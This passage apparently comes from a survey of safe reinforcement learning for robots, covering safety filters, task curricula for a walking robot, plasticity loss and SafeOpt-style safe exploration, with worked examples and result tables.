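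The joint can still reach every position between the limits, but it cannot approach a limit at full speed. At $x = 0.8$ it moves at 60% of the speed that the same $a$ produces in the middle of the range. A barrier function similarly slows the joint near a limit. The slowdown matters mainly for tasks that need fast movements there.

A digital controller moves the robot in short straight steps, which drift off the curved surface, so ATACOM adds a correction that pulls the robot back. According to Robohub, this makes violations as small as the designer likes but never zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) proves that violations stay bounded under disturbances, and reports that a real robot learned to play air hockey this way. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a newer version on simulated tasks, including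 playing air hockey and flying a quadrotor among obstacles.

ATACOM enforces its constraints one step at a time. Robohub illustrates the risk with prey that dodges each predator at every step until the group has surrounded it. *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kicki, Tateo and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that generates whole movements instead, so a designer can check a movement before the robot starts it. The paper reports better results than existing safe-learning methods on tasks such as hitting the puck in air hockey. During training, however, the method penalises violations rather than preventing them, and it counts only those of the average movement, so an exploratory movement may still break a constraint.

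### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

All these methods can block some safe actions. Oh and colleagues considered a filter that never does. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the action that the machine carries out when the learner proposes $a$, a *perfect* filter meets two conditions in every state of the maximal safe set $\Omega^*$:

- $\phi(s,a)$ is a safe action, whatever the learner proposes.
- $\phi(s,a) = a$ whenever $a$ is already safe.

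The learner can treat the filter as part of its environment. It proposes an action, receives a reward and sees the next state, and it doesn't need to know whether the filter intervened. Oh and colleagues proved three things about learning in this environment. First, the machine never leaves $\Omega^*$, even during training. Second, any algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this type also converges in the filtered one. Third, if the learned policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return.

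The machine stays safe at every step because training starts in $\Omega^*$ and every action the filter allows keeps it there. Convergence still holds because a fixed environment combined with a fixed filter is itself a fixed environment.

For the third result, write $q(s,a)$ for the reward of carrying out $a$ plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Then

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} q\big(s, \phi(s,a)\big) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} q(s,a).$$

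On the left, the learner can propose any action, but the machine carries out only safe ones. On the right, the learner chooses directly among the safe actions. The two sides are equal because the filter lets through every safe action and no others. The best value of a state therefore satisfies the same equation in both problems, and that equation has only one solution when the discount factor is below 1.

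In the following example, the learner chooses once among three actions, and both filters replace whatever they block with action A.

| Proposed action | Return without a filter | Return behind a perfect filter | Return behind a cautious filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B, safe but close to the limit | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| C, unsafe | 10 | 5 | 5 |

With the perfect filter, the learner can still earn 7, the best safe return. It cannot earn 10, because only unsafe policies can earn that much, and the theorem does not cover their returns. With the cautious filter, it can earn only 5.

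Which action the filter substitutes does not affect the best return. If the perfect filter replaced C with B, proposing C would also earn 7. The learner might then settle on proposing C, which is harmless only while the filter stays in place. This is why Oh and colleagues tell designers to deploy the policy with the filter used in training.

The same reasoning applies to a fixed filter that is too cautious. A learner behind it can reach the best return among the policies the filter allows. In the three-part split, the filter's entire effect on the best available return then counts as excess caution.

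### Which assumptions fail in practice

The theorem's most important assumption is that a perfect filter exists. Besides some technical conditions, it also assumes that training always starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that the machine, the reward and the filter don't change over time.

Designers can seldom build a perfect filter for a complicated machine. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter for systems with many state variables, contains a similar proof for a perfect filter. The paper adds that the proof does not guarantee the safety of the deployed controller, whose filter is only approximate.

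Real machines also change. An action that is safe when Leo's motors are cold may be unsafe when they are warm, because the friction differs. The assumption of a fixed filter does not hold for a filter whose safe set grows as data come in, at least until the set stops growing.

The definition of safety is also demanding because it requires failure to be impossible, which is a problem if disturbances have no upper limit. In another of Perkins and Barto's experiments, normally distributed random disturbances push the pendulum. A large enough jump is possible at every step, so no controller can guarantee that the pendulum stays upright. If such a jump counted as failure, the maximal safe set would be empty. Designers avoid this by assuming a largest possible disturbance, but the guarantee then holds only if disturbances stay within that limit.

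Finally, the theorem only carries convergence over from the unfiltered problem, and learners with deep neural networks often lack it there too.

### Experiments with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, using a small car with two driven wheels. In Goal, the car had to reach a target without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In Circle, it had to drive quickly along a circle inside a wall. The car observed 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many for an exact reachability calculation.

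They therefore trained a neural network to estimate $V$, together with a fallback policy that steers the car out of danger, and built two filters from them. The *value-based* filter blocks an action when the estimate of $V$ indicates that the car's situation is unsafe. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car stops without a violation. A stopped car stays safe, so this filter is valid even if the network is inaccurate.

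Oh and colleagues compared both filters with two learners that had no filter. One was soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm that the filtered methods also used. Violations ended the episode, which gave unfiltered SAC an incentive to avoid them. The other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected number of violations. They ran each method five times, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

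The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in any run. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered learner. Learners with either filter matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered learners. On Circle, the learner with the rollout-based filter also learned much faster and ended with a clearly higher return than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered car hits the wall because this task rewards speed, while the filter keeps the car on the track, where it collects useful data. On Goal, where the direct route is often clear, the filter made less difference to the speed of learning.

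A filter cannot raise the best possible return, so the unfiltered learners on Circle must have stopped short of it. The experiment shows that a good filter can gain more return by reducing learning error than it loses through excess caution. It cannot rule out some excess caution, because nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks.

The count of zero also excludes the filter's training, which took 2 million simulated steps, 20 times as many as the Goal task. During that training, a learner has to enter dangerous situations to learn which ones are dangerous. Designers can reuse the filter for other tasks on the same machine with the same hazards. But the rollout-based filter also needs a simulator that predicts the car's motion correctly at every step, which it had here because the car was simulated.

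### What can go wrong while learning behind a filter

A common shortcut is to train a policy without a filter and add one afterwards. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports that this often makes performance worse. The policy keeps proposing an action that the filter overrides, and the machine may *chatter*, switching rapidly back and forth. The paper tests ways to include the filter during training, both in simulation and on a small Crazyflie drone, and finds that the policy learns to take the filter into account. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that robots playing a touchdown game learn strategies that avoid needless overrides.

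However, training with a filter can take longer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024), where a drone flies figures of eight, policies trained faster and converged more often when the filter was added only after training. A designer who can train in simulation may prefer this approach, but on real hardware it leaves the drone unprotected while it learns.

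Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, showed why a filter added afterwards can miss the best safe action. Suppose two motors would ideally run at 2 units each, but together they must not exceed 2. An error in the second motor costs nine times as much as one in the first, so the cost of running them at $a_1$ and $a_2$ is

$$(a_1 - 2)^2 + 9(a_2 - 2)^2.$$

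Projection moves the ideal setting, (2, 2), to the closest safe one, (1, 1), which has a cost of $1 + 9 = 10$. The best safe setting, (0.2, 1.8), has a cost of only $3.24 + 0.36 = 3.6$. The closest safe action isn't always the best one, because the distance between actions doesn't account for cost. Gros and colleagues recommend that a learner with estimates for every action pick the safe action with the best estimate.

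Other algorithms adjust the policy directly by estimating which small change to its actions would raise the return. Gros and colleagues proved that projection biases this estimate unless the algorithm corrects for it. When projection moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe set, shifting the proposed action straight towards or away from that edge doesn't change the action taken, so the correction removes that part of the adjustment.

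The correction makes the estimate accurate, but it can leave the learner stuck. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem *action aliasing*. Suppose a filter caps a voltage at 4 V and the best voltage is 3 V. Proposals of 5, 8 and 10 V all become 4 V and earn the same return. If the learner proposes 8 V, moving to 7.9 or 8.1 V doesn't change the return, so it gets no signal to move towards 3 V.

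This does not contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues. The best policy is still available with the filter in place, and a learner that tried 3 V would find it. Aliasing adds to the learning error, which the theorem assumes the algorithm can eliminate.

The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction. Proposing 8 V then scores worse than proposing 7.9 V, so the learner gradually returns to the safe range. But a penalty that is too large may keep the policy further from the limit than necessary.

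### Which kind of filter learns best

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, projection and *replacement*, which swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one. The learners had to stabilise a pendulum and a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. All three methods used the same set of safe states. The researchers ran each method with five learning algorithms, ten times per algorithm.

No filtered learner violated the safety limits, while unfiltered learners kept doing so even after their performance had levelled off. On the drone, replacement had the highest average return and intervened least often. Projection places the machine at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain for the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row can leave it with almost none. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection problem without a solution. Masking worked well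 on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the drone.

Both replacement and projection did better with a penalty for each intervention, and exceeded the average return of the unfiltered learners. Filtered learners also performed better at the start and learned at least as fast.

This ranking may not hold for other tasks. In both of these, the machine should settle at a point well inside the safe set, so staying safe and performing well largely require the same behavior. A random substitute action could do much more harm on a narrow route past an obstacle. Krasowski and colleagues also cite a study of energy management in which a fixed fallback action worked better than random replacement.

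Markgraf and colleagues used four tasks: such a route, a pendulum, a drone and the energy management of a building. They compared two ways to use projection. The designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or build it into the policy, so that the algorithm calculates how each proposed action affects the final one. They proved that the best achievable return is the same either way.

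The two versions learned differently only with some algorithms. With A2C, which chooses its actions partly at random, they were equivalent. With TD3, which learns a single action for each state, several runs failed to converge when the filter was part of the policy, and treating it as part of the environment gave better results on three of the four tasks. Aliasing does less damage when the filter is part of the environment because the learner's imperfect estimates vary slightly across the blocked actions, which can be enough to lead it back to the allowed ones.

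Additional penalties reversed the result for TD3. The best version with the filter inside the policy then did at least as well on every task as the one with the filter in the environment, but needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Penalties slightly lowered A2C's return on the route past obstacles, where the best path runs close to the unsafe region. A designer might therefore start with the filter in the environment and add a penalty only if the learner keeps proposing actions that the filter blocks.

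### How permissive is permissive enough?

The theorem shows that overriding unsafe actions does not in itself lower the best safe return. Oh and colleagues conclude that designers should use the most permissive filter available, but the theorem does not measure how much an imperfect filter reduces that return. The loss can also change suddenly as the filter becomes stricter. Suppose a robot 50 cm wide must pass through a 60 cm gap. A filter that requires 4 cm of clearance on each side causes no loss, because the robot needs only 58 cm. If the filter requires 6 cm, the robot needs 62 cm and loses every policy that uses the gap.

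The designer of a learned filter also has to weigh permissiveness against validity. The value-based filter for the car blocks actions below a chosen safety threshold. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, which was 0.4 for Goal and 0.1 for Circle. Trying thresholds this way on a real machine could cause accidents.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its filter to be permissive as well as safe. The filter earns 1 point for each safe step and loses $1/(1-\gamma)$ points when the machine leaves the safe region, which is 100 points for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99. A further penalty grows with the size of the filter's corrections, so it learns to intervene as little as it can. The designer still has to choose the weight of that penalty. If the weight is too low, the filter may block useful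 actions, and if it is too high, the filter may let dangerous actions through to avoid the penalty.

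## Can the order of tasks make learning safer without ruling policies out?

A safety filter needs some way to predict danger, usually a model or a simulator. A designer who has neither can still choose what the machine practises first. In simulations by Koryakovskiy, a walking robot that first learned to balance fell 27 to 32% less often before reaching a reasonable gait than one that practised walking from the start, but it took 40 to 48% longer to reach that gait.

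### How earlier practice affects later learning

*Curriculum learning* means training a learner on a sequence of tasks, usually from easy to hard. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) divides it into creating the tasks, ordering them and carrying knowledge from one to the next. The learner often carries knowledge over through a *warm start*, which means it begins a new task with the policy it learned on the previous one rather than a randomly initialized policy.

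A warm start is a soft bias because it removes no policies, but it can determine which policy the learner finds. Suppose a gait has one adjustable number, its stride length. The return peaks at 5 points for a stride of 4 cm and at 9 points for 10 cm, with a dip at 6 cm. A learner that improves the stride through small changes ends up at 4 cm if it starts at 5 cm, and at 10 cm if it starts at 7 cm. The lower peak is a *local optimum*, better than everything nearby but not the best overall. In the three-part split, the 4 points lost by ending up at the lower peak are learning error.

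### Balancing before walking

Koryakovskiy took the idea from infants and from stroke patients, who practise balance during rehabilitation. These cases don't establish that it would help robots, since some infants skip crawling and the medical literature gave no definite answer on whether balance practice speeds up the recovery of walking. There was also reason to expect that learning to balance first would hinder a robot, because it might then avoid the unbalancing movements that walking requires.

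The experiments used simulations of Leo and three standard test robots that have no hardware counterpart: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the running robot Halfcheetah. The learner used one neural network for the policy and another to estimate returns, and it learned from random samples of its stored experience.

In the balancing task, Leo lost 75 points for falling and a small amount for the voltage it used. The walking reward added $10\dot s - 1.5$ at every step, where $\dot s$ is the forward speed in m/s, so this term was positive only above 0.15 m/s. In the two-task curriculum, Leo spent 17% of its 300,000 steps on balancing. The three-task curriculum began with balancing the upper body alone. For this stage, Koryakovskiy gave the lower body so much inertia that the knees and ankles could not move.

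The table shows the falls and practice time before each learner reached 63% of direct learning's final return. The averages exclude runs that never reached that level, which were at most one in eight for any method.

| Robot | Order of practice | Falls | Hours | Change in falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Walking only | 4,132 | 1.21 | |
| | Balancing, walking | 3,017 | 1.79 | −27.0% |
| | Upper body, whole body, walking | 2,820 | 1.70 | −31.8% |
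| Hopper | Walking only | 2,407 | 1.31 | |
| | Balancing, walking | 1,243 | 1.56 | −48.4% |
| Halfcheetah | Walking only | 2,830 | 1.69 | |
| | Balancing, walking | 2,027 | 2.10 | −28.4% |
| Walker2d | Walking only | 2,345 | 2.07 | |
| | Balancing, walking | 1,850 | 3.38 | −21.1% |

The dissertation's text says the two-task curriculum reduced Leo's falls by 26.4%, but its fall counts give 27.0%. The difference between two and three tasks was not statistically significant, and neither was the reduction for Walker2d. On the other robots, the best curricula reached about the same final return and walking distance as direct learning, so there is no sign that the order of tasks kept them from learning good gaits.

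The robots benefited only when they carried over their networks. Carrying over the stored experience alone gave the worst results, and Leo fell least when it carried over both.

### Why did the robots fall less?

Koryakovskiy proposed two causes. The first is that balancing is easier than walking, so a robot falls less while learning to balance. The second is that learning to balance *preconditions* the walking policy. When the robot starts to walk, its network still tends to keep it upright, which prevents some risky exploratory actions. Walking experience then gradually replaces this tendency.

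To separate the two causes, Koryakovskiy counted the falls in each period of practice. A robot that explores less also tends to fall less, so each count continued until both learners had explored equally, as measured by the distance from each new state to the nearest earlier one.

| Robot | Balancing period: direct learner | Balancing period: curriculum | Walking period: direct learner | Walking period: curriculum |
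|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | 2,084 | 1,615 | 1,708 | 1,123 |
| Hopper | 1,387 | 808 | 1,150 | 1,122 |
| Halfcheetah | 1,194 | 909 | 994 | 1,185 |
| Walker2d | 1,406 | 852 | 370 | 722 |

All four robots fell less while balancing, which supports the first cause. Only Leo's results clearly support the second. This second test is demanding because the direct learner had already practised walking throughout the balancing period. Leo still fell a third less often than the direct learner. For Hopper and Halfcheetah, the difference was within the margin of error. Walker2d fell almost twice as often as the direct learner, so balancing prepared it less well than the same period of walking practice.

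The robots' build may explain this. The upper body makes up 64% of Leo's mass, close to the human 68%, but only 16% of Walker2d's, so Walker2d has little to balance. Mass distribution can't be the whole explanation, since Hopper and Halfcheetah also have light upper bodies (23% and 25%) and did not do as badly. The feet seem to matter too. In a preliminary experiment, Koryakovskiy moved Walker2d's ankle to the middle of its foot, where Leo's is, and the curriculum then reduced falls significantly.

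Motor commands may explain these differences. Leo, Hopper and Halfcheetah used similar commands for walking and balancing when a foot was on the ground, but Walker2d did not. An easy first task may therefore prepare a robot for a harder one only if both need the same movements.

### When to move on

Koryakovskiy varied the robot Leo's balancing practice from zero to 200,000 time steps and found the fewest falls at about 50,000, or just under half an hour at thirty steps a second. With less practice, Leo fell more often but eventually walked just as far. With more, it fell slightly more often, and its return and distance declined slightly because it kept balancing when it should have been walking. Too little practice caused more falls than too much, so a designer who is unsure should probably choose a longer practice period.

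The switch between tasks can also depend on the robot's performance. In one version, Leo switched to walking once it had balanced for more than five seconds in a set number of test attempts. Requiring ten successes kept the number of falls low but also lowered the return, and requiring only one left Leo poorly prepared for walking. More seriously, in some runs Leo never learned to balance and so never practised walking. A condition for switching tasks can therefore rule policies out instead of only making them less likely to be learned.

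Another version used a small neural network, trained on successful simulated runs, to choose when to move on. It always moved on eventually, but only 83% of its runs reached the target return, compared with 95% of runs on a fixed timetable.

Although the learner used no model, Koryakovskiy relied on a simulator to find good timetables. The search that produced the network's training data took six rounds of 96 runs. On a real robot, such a search would cause far more falls than the timetable could prevent.

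But a rough simulator may be enough. Koryakovskiy raised or lowered the mass of Leo's torso by up to 60% without adjusting the timetable. Among runs that reached the target return, the curriculum still reduced falls by 29 to 48%.

The same runs show how the starting point affects the final policy. When the torso was at least 40% lighter, the curriculum led to higher returns, while direct learning got stuck in a gait that caused frequent falls. When the torso was at least 40% heavier, direct learning found better gaits, and the curriculum learner sometimes got stuck in behaviour that favoured balancing over walking. Both learners had the same policies available but settled in different local optima.

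Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that severe penalties for early violations can similarly keep a learner away from risky regions with high rewards. They instead gave the learner extra inputs that describe how safe its current state is, which reduced violations and improved performance.

### Is faster learning safer?

A robot that learns more slowly can take less damage overall, contrary to the common belief that the fastest learning is the safest, because total damage depends on the damage per hour as well as the hours of learning. Leo's direct learner fell about 3,400 times an hour. The learner with three tasks practiced 40% longer but fell only about 1,660 times an hour, so it fell less in total. Koryakovskiy concluded that longer learning does not necessarily mean more damage. The real Leo's results support this, since it practiced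 squatting with MPML for hours without falling.

The comparison counts only falls, but gears wear even when a robot stays upright. The three-task curriculum avoided 1,312 falls but took 0.49 hours longer. If gears wear at a steady rate, the curriculum reduces total damage unless an hour of wear does at least as much damage as about 2,700 falls. The experiment did not measure gear fatigue, so it can't confirm that total damage decreased. Even 2,820 falls would be too many for the real Leo. Koryakovskiy therefore recommends combining the curriculum with other protection, for instance to offset the extra falls that PADA causes.

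Slow learning also has a limit, because the robot must learn faster than its own behaviour changes, such as when its motors warm up.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict between speed and safety on eight simulated tasks. The learners had to keep penalties, such as those for touching hazards or exceeding a speed limit, within a budget. Of four algorithms compared during training, P3O reached high rewards earliest on average but exceeded the budget most on nearly every task. On a humanoid with a speed limit, its average excess throughout training was larger than the budget. Its final policy met the limit, so a comparison of finished policies would not have shown the problem.

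This does not make slowness good in itself. A learner that hardly moves breaks few limits, and the only one of the four that stayed within the humanoid's budget throughout training barely learned the task.

### An easy task is not always a safe one

Balancing was both easier and safer than walking. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where easier tasks were not always safer. In its simulated maze, a hazardous area lies between the start and the final goals. CURROT, an existing method for generating curricula, begins with nearby goals and moves them towards the final ones as the learner improves. It ignores hazards, so it places many intermediate goals inside the hazardous area. The learner eventually reached every final goal safely, but it often broke the safety limit during training.

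Koprulu and colleagues measured these violations with

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \max(0,\; C_l - D),$$

where $C_l$ is the expected cost in attempt $l$ and $D$ is the permitted cost, here zero. Safe attempts add nothing to the sum, so they can't compensate for unsafe ones.

The paper's method, SCG, first looks for tasks with a low cost, then for tasks with a high reward, and only then moves towards the final tasks while keeping to limits on both. In the maze, it leads the learner round the hazard through a safe corridor. It puts a few early goals in the dangerous area, but the accepted margin around them is wide enough for the learner to succeed from outside the area.

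Koprulu and colleagues compared SCG with eight alternatives in the maze and on two harder tasks, driving a car to a goal and pushing a box. Only SCG achieved both zero final cost and the highest success rate on all three. On each task, it also had fewer violations than any other method that matched those results. Some methods broke the limit less often in the maze but did not learn the task reliably. When SCG skipped its initial search for safe tasks, several of its final box-pushing policies were unsafe.

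SCG gives no guarantee about the number of violations, and it may take several rounds to find safe tasks if the first ones are dangerous. It also needs control over features of the task, such as the position of the goal. This is easy in a simulator but can take a lot of work in a laboratory.

The benefits also vary from task to task. Tomilin and colleagues found that practice on easier versions of a task helped on the hardest version for a humanoid that had to crouch and a walking robot that had to step around hazards, but not for a robot navigating among obstacles. They also tried starting from policies that had learned without any safety limit. On a task with a robot arm, all but one of the algorithms still exceeded the limit after further training. The walking robot benefited, because training directly under the limit had made it more cautious than the limit required.

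Another option is to change the constraints instead of the task. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, tighten the constraints gradually so that the learner can make progress before it has to meet strict requirements. This makes sense in simulation, but on a fragile robot it would allow the most dangerous behaviour when the learner is least competent.

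*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and Shah, 2020) protects the learner with an automatic instructor that returns it to a safe state when it starts to behave dangerously. The instructor requires no information about the task or how the environment works, but it does require controllers that can return the learner to safety. It learns which controller to use by training a series of learners. *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão, 2025) avoids the need for earlier learners by adjusting the curriculum to each learner's own performance.

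### Carrying over what to avoid

A learner can also carry over knowledge of which actions to avoid, instead of a whole policy. Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated floor plan of 21 by 24 cells. The learner already had good policies for reaching four different goals. Their method identified the actions that were bad for all four goals and trained a separate set of estimates to recognise them. Most of these actions would have moved the learner into a wall.

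On the way to a fifth goal, the learner checked its exploratory actions against these estimates. If an action scored below average for its state, the learner rejected it with probability $\rho = 0.95$ and drew another. Karimpanal and colleagues kept $\rho$ below 1 so that the learner could still try any action and correct a mistakenly low score.

They also worked out how much the warnings help. Suppose a state has $A$ actions, of which $U$ are unsafe, and let $C$ be the probability that the estimates recognise an unsafe action. Compared with purely random exploration, the probability of an unsafe exploratory action is then multiplied by

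$$1 - \frac{\rho\,(AC - U)}{A - U}.$$

With four actions, one of them unsafe, perfect estimates reduce the risk to 5% of its original level. At $C = 0.9$ it is 18%, and at $C = 0.5$ it is 68%. At $C = 0.25$ the warnings don't reduce the risk, and below that they increase it because they steer the learner away from safe actions. False alarms mainly slow learning.

In the experiment, the learner with warnings hit fewer obstacles and earned higher returns from the start. The method of García and Fernández, which falls back on a known safe policy, began slightly better but hardly improved.

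The knowledge also depended on the obstacle layout. After small changes to the layout, the old estimates were still a useful starting point for learning new ones. But when Karimpanal and colleagues shifted most obstacles by two cells in each direction, starting with the old estimates was slightly worse than starting without them. The learner must also have mastered the earlier tasks, perhaps after many collisions. The approach therefore makes most sense when that earlier practice was harmless or when many later tasks benefit from it.

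### Warm starts that resist change

Leo's tendency to go on balancing after too much practice may come from *plasticity loss*, the gradual loss of a neural network's ability to learn new things, rather than just from a poor starting point. *AltNet* (2025) notes that the precise cause of plasticity loss is unknown, but links it to *primacy bias*, the tendency of learners to fit their early experience too closely. Koryakovskiy did not measure plasticity, so this explanation is a guess.

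Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of long pretraining. They trained policies for a simulated maze on recorded data for between 250,000 and 2 million steps, then let them continue learning by trial and error. All the policies performed about equally well when trial and error began, but the longer the pretraining, the less they improved afterwards. Those pretrained for a million steps or more barely improved. These policies also had fewer active units in their networks, which Huang and colleagues used as a sign of lost plasticity.

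In a simpler test, the return had two peaks and the recorded data covered only the lower one. The pretrained policy stayed near that peak even though nothing prevented it from leaving. Adding expert data from outside helped only slowly.

To restore plasticity, Huang and colleagues train a new network to imitate the old policy while temporarily freezing a random part of the new network at its initial values. The new network behaves much like the old one but learns more easily. This raised the total score across 16 simulated tasks by 35% with one learning algorithm and 20% with another, although scores on a few tasks fell. In 2018, Koryakovskiy suggested a similar approach of adding untrained neurons for each new task, since they might be easier to train than neurons already shaped by balancing.

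The problem also occurs outside robotics. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that language models become hard to improve by reinforcement learning after too much training on examples.

Shorter pretraining may not fully avoid the problem. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that plasticity falls most sharply very early in training, especially when observations are noisy, and that periodically resetting the network helps. Fully resetting a real robot's network could make the robot start falling again, as it did early in training. Copying the old policy into a fresh network before the robot moves again should be safer, because the robot keeps most of what it has learned about staying upright.

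## Can the limits be loosened as the controller learns?

Besides changing the order of tasks, a designer can let the limits on the machine change during learning. The cautious designer's vehicle, capped at 8 m/s when the wall was 16 m away, could have stopped in time from twice that speed. A learner that measures the stopping distance at 8 m/s can justify raising the cap slightly, then measure again. Each increase recovers some of the return lost to excess caution.

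Suppose the designer knows only that 8 m/s is safe and that the stopping distance grows by at most 4 m for each extra metre per second. At 8 m/s the vehicle stops in 4 m, which leaves 12 m to spare. Going 12/4 = 3 m/s faster adds at most 12 m to the stopping distance, so the learner may raise the cap to 11 m/s. At 11 m/s the vehicle stops in 7.6 m, so by the same calculation the cap can rise to 13.1 m/s. The next caps are 14.4, 15.2 and 15.6 m/s, which approach the true limit of 16 m/s without exceeding it.

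Most methods that loosen limits follow the same cycle:

1. Start in a small region that is known to be safe.
2. Collect data there.
3. Use an assumption of smoothness to work out which nearby points must also be safe.
4. Add those points to the region and repeat.

The usual smoothness assumption is *Lipschitz continuity*, which means that a quantity $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance:

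$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\, d(x, x').$$

In the vehicle example, the designer set $L$ to 4, but the stopping distance grows by only 2 m per m/s near the limit. Overestimating the rate by a factor of two adds a few extra steps. An underestimate is more serious, because with $L = 1$ the first increase would be to 20 m/s and the vehicle would hit the wall.

### SafeOpt and the region it can reach

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this cycle into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It chooses from a finite list of settings, tries one at a time and receives a noisy score. No setting it tries may have a true score below a threshold $h$. The designer supplies the threshold, the constant $L$, at least one safe setting and a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates the score of every setting from the trials so far. The model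 also gives an interval around each estimate, from $\ell(x)$ to $u(x)$, that contains the true score with high probability. Each round has four steps:

1. Add a setting $x'$ to the safe set if $\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$ for some $x$ already in the set.
2. List the safe settings that could be the best, meaning those whose upper end $u$ is at least as high as the highest lower end $\ell$.
3. List the safe settings that could enlarge the set, meaning those that would clear at least one new setting if their true score were $u$.
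4. From the two lists, try the setting with the widest interval and update the model.

In the stride-length example, with a low peak at 4 cm and a high one at 10 cm, suppose a score below 2 means a fall, the score changes by at most 2 points per centimetre, and the robot can choose strides in whole centimetres. If a stride scores $f$, then any stride within $(f-2)/2$ cm of it is known not to cause a fall.

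| Stride (cm) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 3 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Clears strides within (cm) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | – | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

A robot that starts with a 2 cm stride can clear 1 and 3 cm. Trials at 3 cm let it clear 4 cm, and trials at 4 cm let it clear 5 cm. From 5 cm, it cannot clear 6 cm, where it would fall, and 7 cm is too far away to clear. It therefore settles on a 4 cm stride, which earns 5 points. Strides of 7 to 10 cm are also safe, but the robot never tries them.

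In the earlier version of this example, the 4 points lost at the lower peak were learning error, because bolder exploration could have recovered them. With SafeOpt, they result from excess caution, because the safety rule forbids that exploration. The outcome depends on the starting point, since the robot would find the best stride from 8 cm but could not clear anything from 7 cm.

Noise shrinks the reach further. If the lower end $\ell$ at 2 cm is 0.5 points below the true score, that trial clears only strides within 0.85 cm of it, so the robot cannot try 3 cm. Repeating the trial narrows the interval, and once the gap is 0.2 points or less, the robot can try 3 cm.

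Sui and colleagues described the attainable region exactly. If a learner can measure scores to within $\varepsilon$, one round of expansion takes a safe set $S$ to

$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{x : f(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h \text{ for some } x' \in S\}.$$

Repeating this until nothing changes gives the *reachable set*. They proved that, with a probability the designer chooses, SafeOpt tries only safe settings and eventually finds one within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the reachable set. No other algorithm with the same knowledge and precision could establish that a setting outside this set is safe, however it chose its trials.

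Sui and colleagues generated 100 random score functions on a 50-by-50 grid and ran each method for 100 trials from 100 safe starting points per function. SafeOpt did better on average than a simpler rule that always tried the most promising safe setting. The simpler rule sometimes did not try poor settings at the edge of the safe set, which it needed to expand the set. A third method, with no safety rule, ran unsafe trials but found settings better than the best reachable one, which shows that the reachable set excluded good settings on these functions.

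*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied SafeOpt to the controller of a small drone, starting from settings known to be safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) separated the reward from the safety measures, so a safe setting can still earn a low reward. Its guarantee again covers only the reachable set, as does the guarantee in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025).

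According to *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024), violations happen mainly during expansion, while the algorithm probes the edge of the safe set. Wider margins reduce violations but require more trials. The paper recommends backing up the algorithm with emergency shutdowns and physical interlocks, or with a model-based safety filter.

### Crossing a gap with a backup policy

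SafeOpt picks a setting for each trial and doesn't intervene before the trial is scored. On a robot, a controller can monitor the trial and step in before a failure. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) used such interventions to try settings that weren't known to be safe.

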